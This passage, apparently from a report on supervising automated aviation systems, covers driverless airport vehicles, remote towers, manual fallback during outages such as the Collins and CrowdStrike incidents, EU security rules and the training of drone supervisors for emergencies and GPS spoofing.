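One of those staff, Ramesh Kumar Lachimpadi, drove a baggage tractor the year before. He retrained over several months, according to *Opening Address by Mr Jeffrey Siow, Acting Minister for Transport*. *Automated & autonomous vehicles*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, describes the new job as safer and more comfortable because it is indoors. Former drivers also know where buses cut corners and where carts get left, which a supervisor without that experience would have to learn from a screen.

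CAAS's *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025), from Singapore's aviation regulator, defines the operator's role as giving commands such as "proceed" or "stop" rather than steering. ("Airside" is the restricted part of an airport, where the aircraft are.) The vehicle should carry out a command only if it determines that the command is safe. This check should stop an operator who misreads a camera picture from sending a tractor into a parked aircraft, and it offers some protection if an intruder gets into the control centre's software. However, a tractor with a faulty sensor may reject a safe command, and then someone has to drive it.

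To keep operators alert, CAAS suggests technology that detects inattention, regular alertness checks or planned rest. Operators need an airfield driving permit, training on the particular vehicle and a practical test. The test covers hazards, takeovers, emergencies and the ability to keep concentrating, and operators should repeat it after a long time away from the vehicle.

Before a new type of vehicle carries loads without a safety driver, the airport has to test the control centre as well as the vehicle. Testers disable the control centre's functions or the vehicle's cameras, leave the vehicle stuck behind an obstacle and, where relevant, send it an unsafe command. They also have to run the vehicle for at least 3,500 kilometres or 175 hours in daylight during this phase.

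Each company's contingency plan must cover cyber-attacks, fires, failures of the control centre and the absence of the remote operator. A vehicle that detects an attack should stop safely and stay stopped until a person has securely taken over. If the airport's first findings show that automatic driving directly caused an accident, all vehicles of that model should stop as soon as possible. This is the same precaution as holding other drones after one disappears, and it could leave an airport without any of its tractors within minutes.

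STAT Times' *SATS introduces autonomous cargo vehicles at Changi* (2026) reports that the ground handling company SATS is now piloting autonomous vehicles for smaller loads in Singapore. They carry up to 800 kilograms between its terminals and freight companies' warehouses.

### American and industry guidance

The United States has moved more slowly. The FAA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) Technology on Airports* (2024) stated that the agency had not authorised driverless vehicles airside at certificated airports, which include those with scheduled airline flights. By May 2025, an FAA bulletin let airport owners approve or refuse tests of these vehicles, at the owners' own financial and operational risk.

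Until the agency sets standards, an airport that uses driverless vehicles to meet a federal requirement must also use traditional methods. If a driverless vehicle patrols the perimeter fence, for example, the airport still needs its usual way of keeping intruders out. The rule is mainly a precaution against unproven technology, but it also keeps people in practice with the traditional methods.

The FAA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems on Airports* lists self-driving aircraft tugs among the vehicles the agency is studying. Some airlines already push aircraft back with remote-controlled tugs, but a worker walks beside the aircraft and steers, so the work is still manual. A supervisor of self-driving tugs would have a harder job than Changi's operators, because a tug that stops halfway through a pushback leaves an aircraft across the taxiway.

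Many companies follow IATA's handling manual. According to IATA, an earlier edition introduced procedures for reporting sensor failures in autonomous vehicles. AviationPros' *IATA Updates Ground Operations Standards for Autonomous GSE and Ramp Safety* reports that the 2027 edition adds requirements for cybersecurity and for marking the vehicles.

### Controllers who watch an airport from elsewhere

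Researchers have studied remote air traffic control towers much more than driverless tractors. Cameras at the airport send live video to a control room, where a controller watches the runway on a wall of screens, often with labels beside the aircraft. Örnsköldsvik in Sweden became the first airport with such a tower in 2015, and London City Airport followed in 2021.

Most of these controllers look after one airport at a time. In "multiple" operation, one controller serves two or more small airports simultaneously, which saves staff where only a few flights arrive each day. The job raises the same problem of dividing attention between places, although the controller still decides who may land and is not supervising automation.

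Suppose each airport needs the controller's full attention for ten minutes in every hour, at random times. With two airports, the chance that the second needs attention while the controller is busy with the first is about 17 percent. With three, the chance that at least one of the other two needs attention during that time is about 31 percent. Controllers can reduce these clashes by keeping one aircraft at its stand for a few minutes while another lands elsewhere. They have less freedom to delay an aircraft that is already on its final approach.

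Ireland tested remote air traffic control in 2016, when controllers in Dublin served Cork and Shannon airports. The Irish authorities concluded that one controller could safely serve two airports in light traffic.

In *How much is too much on monitoring tasks?*, Li, Kearney and colleagues (2018) used eye tracking to examine the workload of monitoring two airports. They analysed 32 scenarios in which one controller did work previously shared by up to four people. How controllers divided their gaze between displays changed significantly with the task. A layout that suits a landing may therefore be poor for an aircraft taxiing out, so designers cannot judge it by one kind of task.

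Eye movements show where a controller is looking but not how much spare capacity the controller has left. A controller can also look straight at an aircraft and forget it a moment later. The study is therefore better evidence on how to arrange the screens than on how many airports one person can handle.

A remote tower also concentrates the risk of failure. If the video fails at a centre that serves five airports, controllers may lose their view of all five runways at once. The centre needs a backup plan for each airport, such as a second video link or a limit of one moving aircraft at a time.

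### Returning to manual work

Manual fallback has six steps. Suppose the check-in software at an airport begins to fail on several desks:

1. **Isolate the system.** Technicians disconnect the affected computers to stop the problem spreading, although this may also shut down desks that still work.
2. **Declare the reduced mode.** A manager announces which flights staff will handle by hand, and from when. Otherwise, one agent may assign a seat on paper while another assigns it on a screen.
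3. **Cut traffic to what people can handle.** The airport asks airlines to delay or cancel flights before the terminal fills up.
4. **Work from paper or backup tools.** Agents write boarding passes and bag tags, and tick off names on a printed list at the gate.
5. **Restore the system.** Technicians clean or rebuild the computers, try them on a few desks and reconnect the rest gradually.
6. **Reconcile the records.** Staff enter everything they did on paper, including who boarded and which bags went with them.

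The last step is easy to neglect because passengers are moving again by then. The software has no record of a bag with a handwritten tag until someone enters it. Similarly, if a driver moves a container during an outage, the restored software may send a driverless tractor to collect it from its old location.

Cutting traffic is the hardest decision, because managers have to disappoint passengers before the queue shows that they were right. Suppose 600 passengers an hour arrive at 12 desks. With working software, each takes one minute, so the desks can handle 720 an hour. By hand, each takes three minutes, and the desks can handle only 240. After three hours the queue is:

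(600 − 240) × 3 = 1,080 people

When the software returns, the desks can handle 120 more people an hour than arrive, so the queue from a three-hour failure takes another nine hours to clear, and flights are disrupted for twelve hours in total. To stop the queue growing, the airport would have to cut the number of people arriving by 60 percent from the start of the failure.

The gap between automated and manual capacity can be even larger in air traffic control. When Britain's automatic flight-plan system failed in August 2023, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, a small fraction of the normal rate.

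### Three outages

Three recent events tested different parts of this process: an attack, a faulty update and a failure of communication lines.

| | Collins Aerospace, September 2025 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Newark, April–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Shared check-in and boarding software | Windows computers with a security program | Controllers' radar displays and radios |
| How long | Several days | Faulty update available for 78 minutes; repairs took days | About 90 seconds, twice |
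| Flights affected | In Brussels, 25 departures cancelled on the first day and 50 on the second | More than 5,000 cancelled worldwide on the first day; about 7,000 at Delta in five days | Hundreds delayed or cancelled, then months of reduced schedules |
| What staff did | Wrote boarding passes and tags; used laptops and tablets | Repaired computers one by one; wrote boarding passes; rebuilt crew schedules | Held departures and limited arrivals |

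#### Collins Aerospace

Collins makes MUSE, software that lets several airlines share check-in desks and gates. Its parent company, RTX, told American regulators that on 19 September 2025 it discovered ransomware on systems supporting MUSE. Ransomware locks up data until the victim pays. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin were among the airports affected.

Agents went back to pen and paper, and staff at Brussels Airport also checked people in on laptops and tablets. Online check-in still worked for many passengers, so the desks did not have to handle everyone. The airport cancelled about 11 percent of its departures on the Saturday and 19 percent on the Sunday, then asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's. The growing cuts suggest that the airport could manage by hand for a weekend but could not keep up with working-week traffic that way.

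British Airways kept flying almost normally from Heathrow because it had a backup system. Other airlines there did not, so preparation seems to have mattered more than how well agents could write boarding passes by hand.

According to a Heathrow staff memo reported by the BBC, the attack might have corrupted more than 1,000 computers, and technicians had to repair most of them in person. The memo also said that Collins had rebuilt and restarted its systems before discovering that the intruders were still inside. A restored system can look normal while still compromised, as a GPS receiver can after spoofing, which is a good reason to test a few desks before reconnecting them all.

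#### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people often had to restart computers that had already crashed and delete a file by hand.

Some agents in India wrote boarding passes by hand, as their European colleagues did a year later. The worst problems were where passengers could not see them. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American competitors recovered much sooner. Delta said one of its crew-tracking tools could not keep up with the number of changes.

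The tool relied on records of where each pilot and flight attendant was, how long they had worked and which aircraft they were qualified for. Thousands of crew members were in unexpected places, so those records were out of date as soon as the computers restarted. Delta could not update them fast enough, and each further cancellation left more crews in the wrong city. Staff had to match many crews to flights by hand.

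Unlike boarding passes, which staff can write one at a time, a crew schedule has to be worked out as a whole because each change affects other flights. The best manual fallback may be to cancel enough flights to make the schedule simple again. Delta's experience suggests doing this early, although one airline's experience cannot show how many cancellations that would have prevented.

#### Newark

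Newark airport, near New York, relies on approach controllers in Philadelphia. On 28 April 2025 those controllers lost both radar and radio for about 90 seconds because a communication line failed and the backup did not take over immediately. It happened again early on 9 May.

Controllers have no paper substitute for a radar screen that they can switch to in 90 seconds. Aircraft continued on their last instructions, and pilots could still watch for other aircraft and had collision-avoidance systems as further protection. Controllers can keep aircraft apart without radar by using pilots' position reports and much larger gaps, but they have to create those gaps before the radar fails or spend many minutes creating them afterwards.

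The remedy was therefore to reduce traffic and keep it low. United Airlines cut 35 round trips a day from its Newark schedule. The FAA later limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway works, and 34 of each at other times. The outages, the runway works and a shortage of controllers all contributed to these limits.

Some controllers took leave to recover from the stress, which made the shortage worse. Few contingency plans allow for such absences. An airport that needs extra people for manual work may have fewer available the next day, even if nobody was hurt.

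### What Part-IS requires

Part-IS is the European Union's set of information-security rules for aviation. The rules began to apply to airport operators on 16 October 2025, less than a month after the Collins attack, and to airlines and air traffic services on 22 February 2026. These organisations have to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety, including risks that reach them through other companies.

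The rules divide incidents into detection, response and recovery. When a warning arrives, staff must start the actions the organisation has already chosen, contain the attack, and control how the affected equipment fails. For a driverless tractor, controlling the failure could mean making sure it stops when its commands are no longer trustworthy.

To recover, the organisation has to remove the cause or reduce it to a tolerable level, and bring the affected equipment to a safe state within a time it set beforehand. A safe state can involve reduced service, as when a remote tower may be safe but has closed its airport to arrivals. The organisation must also report serious incidents to its regulator within 72 hours and follow up with details of its recovery.

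Part-IS requires an organisation to have enough staff to do its security work and a process to make sure they are competent. Staff must acknowledge their responsibilities, and the organisation must establish the identity and trustworthiness of people with access to its systems and data.

Part-IS is about safety, and long queues are seldom dangerous, so the rules largely don't cover whether check-in agents can write bag tags by hand. An airport could meet every requirement and still have to cancel half its flights after an attack like the one on Collins. Other European law on essential services covers continuity more directly. The gap in Part-IS matters less for air traffic controllers, because a loss of radar is plainly a safety problem and separate rules require controllers to train for abnormal situations.

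### Rehearsing an attack

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, rehearsed something close to the Collins attack seven years before it happened. In June 2018, about 900 specialists from 30 countries took part in its Cyber Europe exercise. In the scenario, check-in machines failed, agents could not use their computers, baggage reclaim stopped and more than half of the flights were grounded.

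Most participants joined from their normal workplaces and had to investigate the technical problems, share information and use their continuity plans. The exercise was a good test of whether specialists in different countries could work together, but it could not test whether gate agents knew where to find the paper tags.

International standards already call for airports to hold a full emergency exercise at least every two years, usually with a simulated crash, fire crews and volunteers playing casualties. An airport could rehearse for a cyber-attack in a similar way by switching ten check-in desks to manual processing of real passengers for a morning, with extra staff on standby. A discussion around a table costs less, but it may not reveal, for example, that the printer for the emergency passenger lists depends on the failed network.

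Air traffic services cannot sensibly turn off the radar while aircraft are using it, so they practise failures in simulators. They also move staff to a backup control room at quiet times and agree with neighbouring centres on who will take which traffic. Eurocontrol supports a European crisis group that brings together airlines, airports and air traffic services and has used cyber-attacks in its exercises.

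The exercises are most useful when someone measures the results. If a plan assumes that agents can check in 240 passengers an hour by hand, but they manage only 150 in the exercise, the airport can calculate how many more flights it would have to cut.

### Whether staff can still do the work by hand

Staff at Brussels and Berlin could still check in passengers by hand, though slowly. An agent can learn to write a boarding pass from a colleague in a few minutes. Better manual skills would have helped less at Delta, where no scheduler could keep thousands of crew movements in mind, and at Newark, where no controller could have rearranged busy airspace in 90 seconds.

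Driving a tractor with loaded carts between parked aircraft takes practice. Haneda's ramp staff stay in practice because they still drive other tractors every day. If 30 of them shared the 47 takeovers, each would have had only one or two in about six months, far too few to maintain the skill without other driving.

That could happen as the fleets grow. Japan Airlines hopes to go from 4 self-driving tractors to 20 at Narita by the 2027 financial year, and each one removes some ordinary driving. Unlike Ramesh Kumar Lachimpadi at Changi, new supervisors may never have worked as drivers. CAAS's repeat test after a long absence would catch some people whose driving has become poor, but only if the airport decides how long an absence requires a test.

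Regular manual shifts would be a more direct solution. If an airline had one worker drive one of its automated tractors each day, 30 workers could each drive about once a month. The airline would lose a little of the labour saving, but it would find out whether it still had enough drivers to take over if all the automated tractors stopped.

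## How operators are trained for recovery

People who supervise aircraft have to learn most of their recovery skills in a course, usually in a simulator, because they cannot practise handling a failing battery on a real delivery. Ground staff have more chance to practise on the job, since they can keep up their driving skills by taking a turn on an ordinary tractor.

Course designers first break the job into tasks. Recovering from a lost link, for example, includes noticing the loss, switching to a backup link, commanding the drone to return and telling colleagues. The designers then look for the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm, such as switching links, where a minute's delay could lose the drone. They write scenarios that require those tasks, decide what counts as a pass, and test trainees without helping them. Because skills fade, they also decide how often operators have to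 repeat the training.

### NASA Langley's course

NASA's Langley centre went through these steps in 2023, when it needed remote pilots who could command small drones without a safety pilot watching from the field. According to Revesz and colleagues, researchers interviewed Langley's drone operators about how they made decisions and watched them work on simulated and real missions. The researchers used these findings to produce a hierarchical task analysis, which divides each goal into smaller goals until each is an action that an instructor can teach and check. The analysis also identified where operators get each piece of information and how their work changes during a flight.

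Langley's safety case, the document explaining why the flights are safe enough, added 14 activities that a pilot in command had to perform competently, including programming the lost-link settings and coordinating the crew.

Only five applicants met the entry requirements. Applicants needed two earlier qualifications, one for operating a ground control station near the aircraft and one for operating it remotely under a safety pilot. They also needed a medical examination and training in crew resource management, which teaches people to use the whole team's knowledge and speak up about problems. The two instructors had more than 1,500 hours of drone flying between them.

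The course took two days in the simulator and a third for evaluation. Trainees learned the software, planned a flight and passed a 40-minute check before moving on. They then spent two and a half hours on normal flights and practised nine emergencies in random order:

| Simulated emergency | What the trainee has to judge |
|---|---|
| GPS fails | Whether to let the drone land by itself or cut its motors before it drifts over the boundary |
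| One command link fails | When to switch to the backup |
| A light aircraft appears without broadcasting its position | How soon to descend to 200 feet, having seen it only on a separate airspace display |
| The same happens, and the drone has to land away from base | Which landing site is safe to use |
| An aircraft that does broadcast its position approaches | Whether the drone's automatic avoidance is enough |
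| The drone avoids traffic close to its boundary | Whether the traffic or the boundary is the greater danger |
| A motor fails | Whether the drone can still reach a landing site |
| The battery drains unusually fast | How quickly the drone has to come down |
| Both links fail and another aircraft approaches | What to tell the crew, since commands no longer work |

During the evaluation, the trainees said aloud what they were thinking while equipment recorded their mouse clicks and eye movements. An instructor judged their decisions, confidence, communication and use of procedures, and whether they had dealt with the emergency. Trainees who mishandled a scenario discussed it with the instructor and tried again, and nobody had to repeat a scenario more than once. All five qualified, and each made three or four live flights. To stay qualified, they have to meet a 90-day requirement for recent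 experience.

#### What the instructors learned

Having trainees explain each step and why they took it helped, because some knew a procedure without understanding it. Trainees who flew often and had flown recently tended to be overconfident. They rushed and sometimes skipped steps, and their explanations showed that they misunderstood some of the systems. Trainees with less experience responded late and said little to the crew, but improved as they came to understand the procedures.

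These observations cast doubt on one of Langley's pass standards. Instructors measured a trainee's confidence by how promptly the trainee carried out their commands, without hesitation or error. But a pilot who hesitates because an instruction looks wrong may be safer, particularly during a cyber-attack.

The instructors also found that trainees absorbed less after four hours of training in a day and forgot some of the material when two or three weeks passed between sessions. The simulator was awkward to use because an engineer had to be there to trigger each failure. Revesz and colleagues recommend simpler controls that let an instructor change a scenario while it is running.

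#### What five trainees cannot show

Five passes out of five is weak evidence about future trainees. If only 55 percent of similar people could pass the course, all five in a group would still pass about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The passes also depended on the judgement of instructors who knew which failure was coming and when. Langley had no control group, so some trainees might have handled the emergencies as well without the course. Revesz and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest comparing trainees with an untrained group before and after the course, and testing later how much people remember.

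All five trainees already knew the drones, and each commanded only one at a time. Wisk therefore cannot use the results to determine how long a newcomer would need to learn to supervise three air taxis.

The emergencies were also easier to predict than their random order suggests. Trainees in that part of the course knew that something would go wrong on every flight, and one who kept track of the earlier emergencies could have guessed the ninth. On most real flights nothing goes wrong, so a supervisor first has to realise that an emergency has begun.

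### Why rehearsed emergencies may not be enough

Airline pilots have long practised emergencies in a predictable form. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with emergencies that matched their training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven, quoted in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), said this was because the usual drills leave out the step of recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

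A supervisor could easily have the same gap. If her instructor always signals a lost link with a red banner, she learns to respond to red banners. On a real flight, the only sign of a lost link may be that a drone's battery reading has not changed for a minute.

Surprise can disrupt even a response that a pilot is ready to use. PsyPost (2018) described an experiment in which pilots knew that their aircraft would stall (lose lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle) at a particular landmark. For some pilots, the researchers distracted them with a question about motion sickness, then made the aircraft stall about five seconds early. Those pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely than the others.

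#### Unpredictable and varied practice

In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO tested unpredictable practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots each practised 14 short runs in a simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft, a type most of them did not know well. In every run, an engine or the rudder failed. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated much the same run several times. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, at different moments and in different winds. Before each new pair of runs, the researchers told this group only that something would go wrong.

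All 20 pilots then flew a harder test from another airport. One engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately but never together, and had to work out for themselves how to land.

Nine of the ten pilots who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air.

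During practice, the pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the rudder failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by progress during the session might have chosen the worse one.

The practice lasted only about 30 minutes and the test followed soon afterwards, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. The successful group had both more surprise and more variety in its practice, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The test also depended on hand flying, which most supervisors do not do. The idea should carry over to supervision, since the pilots had to understand an unfamiliar combination of faults, but researchers would have to test it with supervisors.

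Too much variety may also cause problems. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) taught 76 volunteers a computer game in which they disarmed mines by pressing keys in the right order. Some practised one procedure at a time, some mixed the procedures from the start, and some practised them separately before mixing them.

Trainees who had practised one procedure at a time were slowest when the mines came in mixed order, while those who had mixed the procedures from the start made the most errors with a new kind of mine. Neither difference remained a week later.

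These results suggest teaching each procedure separately, then mixing them, and repeating the mixed practice regularly. The evidence is modest because the volunteers played a game at home and almost a third of those who signed up did not finish.

Predictable drills are still worth keeping, because a supervisor who has 30 seconds to find a landing site for a drone needs a response she hardly has to think about. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) also found that pilot trainees performed better and felt less anxious in familiar scenarios.

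#### Staying calm

Some airlines teach pilots to calm themselves before they diagnose a problem. Researchers distinguish startle, a fast physical reaction to something like a loud bang, from surprise, which people feel when events do not fit their expectations. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 pilots each flew eight simulated flights, with events such as a lightning strike, shifting cargo and a blank display. The pilots also pressed a button in response to numbers they heard. Pilots who were more startled responded more slowly, but surprise had no significant link to response speed.

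A supervisor on the ground feels no jolt and hears no bang, so startle probably affects her less than a pilot on board. That does not mean surprise is harmless. Responding to numbers for 28 seconds tests mental speed, and a pilot could do it well while misunderstanding the failure.

*Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 pilots at a European airline that teaches a "reset" method. The pilot announces a reset, sits back, breathes slowly, relaxes their muscles and checks on the other pilot. Of the 217 who had experienced startle or surprise in flight, 85 (39 percent) had used the method, and 71 of them found it moderately or very useful. But the respondents were a small share of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots, and those who liked the method may have been more willing to answer.

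Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which the method is hardest to use in the situations where it would help most. Other trials had similar trouble:

- Only 18.4 percent of 38 pilots used a related method during an airline's simulator training, as Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*.
- A European method helped 19 pilots manage unexpected events in training, but few of them used it later in real flights, according to Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA.

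A single lesson in staying calm seems unlikely to help supervisors much. They might find it easier to remember to pause if the pause included a step that protects other aircraft, such as holding departures before diagnosing the problem.

### Skill loss and refresher training

Langley's trainees had begun to forget what they learned after gaps no more than a quarter as long as its 90-day currency period. People usually forget new material faster than skills they have practised many times, so the two periods are not directly comparable. Even so, an uneventful flight every 90 days would not keep emergency skills fresh.

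If a pilot also practises one of the nine emergencies every 90 days, they repeat each one only every 810 days, or more than two years. With three emergencies per session, the interval falls to about nine months.

Skills also fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

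Those three skills matter more to a supervisor than hand flying does. The result also fits Petitt's (2018) argument, in *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, that poor understanding of automation may have contributed more to recent accidents than lost flying skill did.

Regular work with automation can make people better at supervising it even as their manual skill declines, according to research cited in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Refresher training can therefore spend little time on everyday commands and would be better focused on diagnosing problems without the usual displays and on parts of the automation that supervisors rarely see.

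One way to teach those parts is to let people explore them. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) suggest that this may help prevent automation surprises, in which a system does something its user did not expect. For example, a supervisor could abandon a simulated landing, change the aircraft's height, and see whether the aircraft still follows its stored route. The crews of the Global Hawk that crashed in North Dakota did not understand this kind of logic well enough.

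An operator can choose a refresher interval by measuring how quickly its own staff forget. If 98 percent of supervisors handle a lost link correctly just after training, 92 percent after a month and 75 percent after three months, the operator would need to repeat the training about monthly to keep the figure at 90 percent or higher. Staff may need a refresher on another emergency only once a year, so a single interval would waste time on some skills and neglect others.

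### Competency-based and evidence-based training

Airlines increasingly judge pilots by what they can do instead of how many hours they have trained. In competency-based training, instructors assess broad abilities, such as managing workload, by looking for particular behaviours. The Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *Guidance Material for Training Instructors* (2026) defines an observable behaviour as a single role-related behaviour that can be observed, whether or not it can be measured. For a supervisor, an observable behaviour might be "compares the map with radar before choosing a landing site".

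Competency-based training began in 2006 with a new kind of airline pilot licence and has since spread to cabin crew, dispatchers and controllers, according to *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale. In 2026 EASA used the same principles in *ED Decision 2026/004/R* to set standards for new air traffic controllers.

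Such a programme needs a list of competencies, a grading scale with a written description of each grade, instructors who apply the scale consistently, and a way to find out whether the training works. Yann Renier of IATA told Halldale that many organisations believe they comply just because they use the competency list.

Evidence-based training applies the method to pilots' regular refresher courses. Airlines choose scenarios based on accidents, incidents, everyday flights and earlier training, an aim ICAO set out in its *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013). If an airline finds many rushed approaches to one airport in its flight data, its pilots practise those instead of repeating a fixed list every year. ICAO replaced the manual with a new edition in April 2026.

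The grades are useful only if instructors agree. If one instructor gives a recorded flight four out of five and another gives it two, the grade depends more on the instructor than on the pilot. Evidence-based programmes already have to check that instructors grade consistently, and ICAO will require more rigorous checks across competency-based training from 2028. Course designers will also have to demonstrate from that year that they can design a competency-based programme. Langley could have relied less on one instructor's judgement by having both instructors grade the same recordings separately.

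Competency-based training would suit supervisors better than the five hours of experience in the proposed Part 108. Evidence-based training is harder to copy from airlines, because they can draw on data from millions of flights, while an air taxi company may have only a few hundred. Halldale's *eVTOL Training* reported in September 2026 that training standards and syllabuses had yet to converge even for electric aircraft with a pilot on board.

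A new company could start with smaller events, such as alerts that supervisors answered late or handoffs in which someone forgot to mention a fault. It would also need records of these events to judge its training. Hancock and colleagues note that accidents are now so rare that even airlines cannot easily tell whether a safety course prevents them.

### Practising handoffs as a team

Langley's instructors assessed how trainees communicated with the crew, but none of the nine emergencies involved handing a drone to another pilot. Supervisors who share a fleet need to practise handovers together, because each can do their own part correctly and still misunderstand the other.

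Hancock and colleagues report that joint training can build trust and improve communication, and that some instructors credit it with preventing misunderstandings between pilots and other crew members. This evidence is mostly opinion rather than measured results, but joint training is also the only way to test a handoff properly.

A useful exercise would give two supervisors different information. The first has two healthy drones and a third with a draining battery, while the second is dealing with a closed landing site. The instructor watches which drones they transfer, whether the receiving supervisor repeats the faults back, and whether both agree on who has control. A minute later, the instructor freezes the screens and asks the receiving supervisor where each drone will go if its link fails. If she does not know, the briefing was inadequate, even if the transfer looked smooth.

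Hancock and colleagues describe a course by the airline Luxair that teaches crews to watch for three problems. One part of the team may become overloaded by compensating for too many faults elsewhere, people may pursue conflicting goals, or they may stick with a response that used to work.

All three could arise in the exercise. The receiving supervisor might keep accepting drones until she can no longer follow them, while a fleet manager presses her to keep deliveries on time. She might also rely on the usual alternate landing site without checking that it is open. Supervisors should therefore practise refusing a handoff and deciding what to do when a colleague refuses theirs.

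### How a cyber-attack changes the exercise

Langley's GPS exercise is a good basis for cyber training because it makes trainees look for information from sources other than GPS. But trainees in that exercise can quickly tell that GPS has failed, whereas a spoofing exercise should begin without a clear alarm.

The trainee should then see conflicting evidence. For example, the map might show a drone exactly on its route while radar shows it 300 metres to the east. She has to decide which source to stop trusting and which commands depend on it. She does not have to prove that someone is attacking the drone, and trying to could use up the time she needs to land it.

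Some exercises should contain a fault that isn't an attack, such as a broken radar, and others should contain no fault. If every discrepancy in training turns out to be an attack, trainees will learn to declare one whenever two readings differ. Instructors should count false alarms as well as missed attacks.

Trainees may also trust a simulator too much. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), a paper on remote operators of autonomous ships, warns that simulator training can encourage unquestioning trust in automation. One reason was that trainees rarely questioned the settings their instructors had prepared. Instructors could counter this by sometimes putting a mistake in the flight file, such as a closed alternate landing site.

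Supervisors also need practice in reporting an incident, because investigators will want to know what the equipment was doing. Restarting a frozen workstation may bring the map back but erase useful records. Once the aircraft are safe, or if she can continue from another workstation, the supervisor should leave the affected one for technicians. She should also save any recordings and note times from a separate clock.

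The operator's report should separate what she saw from what she suspects. She should write "At 10:16 the map and radar positions of Drone 1 differed by 400 metres", which investigators can check, rather than "Drone 1 was hacked".

Airlines are still debating how much of this training to require. Halldale's *The Invisible Threat*, an announcement for a 2025 training conference, listed whether spoofing drills in simulators should be mandatory as one of the questions for its panel.

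#### An illustrative session

The one-hour training session below is an illustration and has not been tested. The trainee supervises three delivery drones, and a colleague at the next workstation supervises two others. The instructor plays the air traffic controller and the fleet manager.

| Minute | What happens | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The instructor describes an ordinary shift, without saying whether anything will go wrong | Checks the weather, the interference map and the stored lost-link plans |
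| 5–12 | The drones make routine deliveries | Monitors them and answers a radio call |
| 12 | Drone 1's map position starts to drift away from its radar position, with no alarm | May not notice yet |
| 14 | The difference reaches 200 metres | Looks for a third source, such as the drone's camera |
| 16 | The difference reaches 400 metres, and Drone 2 starts to drift in the same way | Holds departures and stops trusting GPS for both drones |
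| 17 | The controller asks where Drone 1 is | Gives the radar position and says that GPS is unreliable |
| 18 | The screen suggests "return to base" | Rejects it because it depends on GPS, and sends both drones on a fixed heading towards open fields |
| 20 | Drone 3, several miles away, finds its landing spot blocked | Hands it to the colleague, with a warning about GPS |
| 23 | Drones 1 and 2 reach the fields | Confirms this by radar and camera, then lands them |
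| 26 | GPS looks normal again, and the fleet manager asks to resume deliveries | Refuses until the readings have stayed normal for an agreed time |
| 28–35 | Nothing new happens | Saves recordings, writes down times and marks both drones for inspection |
| 35–50 | The instructor replays the session | Explains what she believed at each point, and why |
| 50–60 | A short second run begins with a similar disagreement, but the radar is at fault | Checks a third source and does not declare an attack |

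To pass, the instructor could require the trainee to hold departures within two minutes of Drone 2's first drift and to avoid commands that depend on GPS. The time she takes to notice the problem with Drone 1 would be a poor pass standard because it depends so much on the display. If eight in ten trainees notice nothing until the second drone drifts, the control station probably needs an alert for mismatches between GPS and radar.

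### Does training excuse poor design?

In NASA's wildfire simulation, eight of ten pilots failed to act on a draining battery until software alerted them. A company might respond to such a result by adding a training course instead of an alert. A half-day course usually costs less than new software, and after an accident the company can say that its supervisor had the right training. The supervisor is then blamed for missing something that most people would have missed. Teaching pilots to watch batteries more carefully would be a poor substitute for an alarm.

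But better design cannot remove every surprise. Hancock and colleagues argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. Aircraft also meet changes in their surroundings, such as the crane that two Amazon drones hit in Arizona. Better sensors might prevent that accident, but supervisors would still face problems the designers had not considered.

Hancock and colleagues point out that nobody can train directly for an unknown event, because a person who had practised it would be repeating a learned response. Supervisors can, however, practise habits that are useful in many emergencies, such as comparing independent sources of information, holding other aircraft and giving up an explanation that no longer fits. The Delft experiment offers some support for this, because varied practice helped pilots deal with a combination of faults they had never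 met. Those faults were similar to the ones they had practised, so the experiment is weaker evidence about completely new problems.

Training records can help a company tell a design problem from a training problem. If one supervisor in 20 misses an alert in the simulator, that supervisor probably needs more practice. If 12 in 20 miss it, the company should change the alert before it pays for another course.

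## Simulators and other training aids

The one-hour session with three delivery drones needs a map, a radar display, a camera picture and a way to make them show conflicting information. A desktop computer can provide all of this, but other exercises need the aircraft's own electronics, a moving cockpit or a whole airport. Every aid leaves out some part of real operations, and instructors have to know how it differs from them, because trainees may come to rely on a clue that exists only in the simulator.

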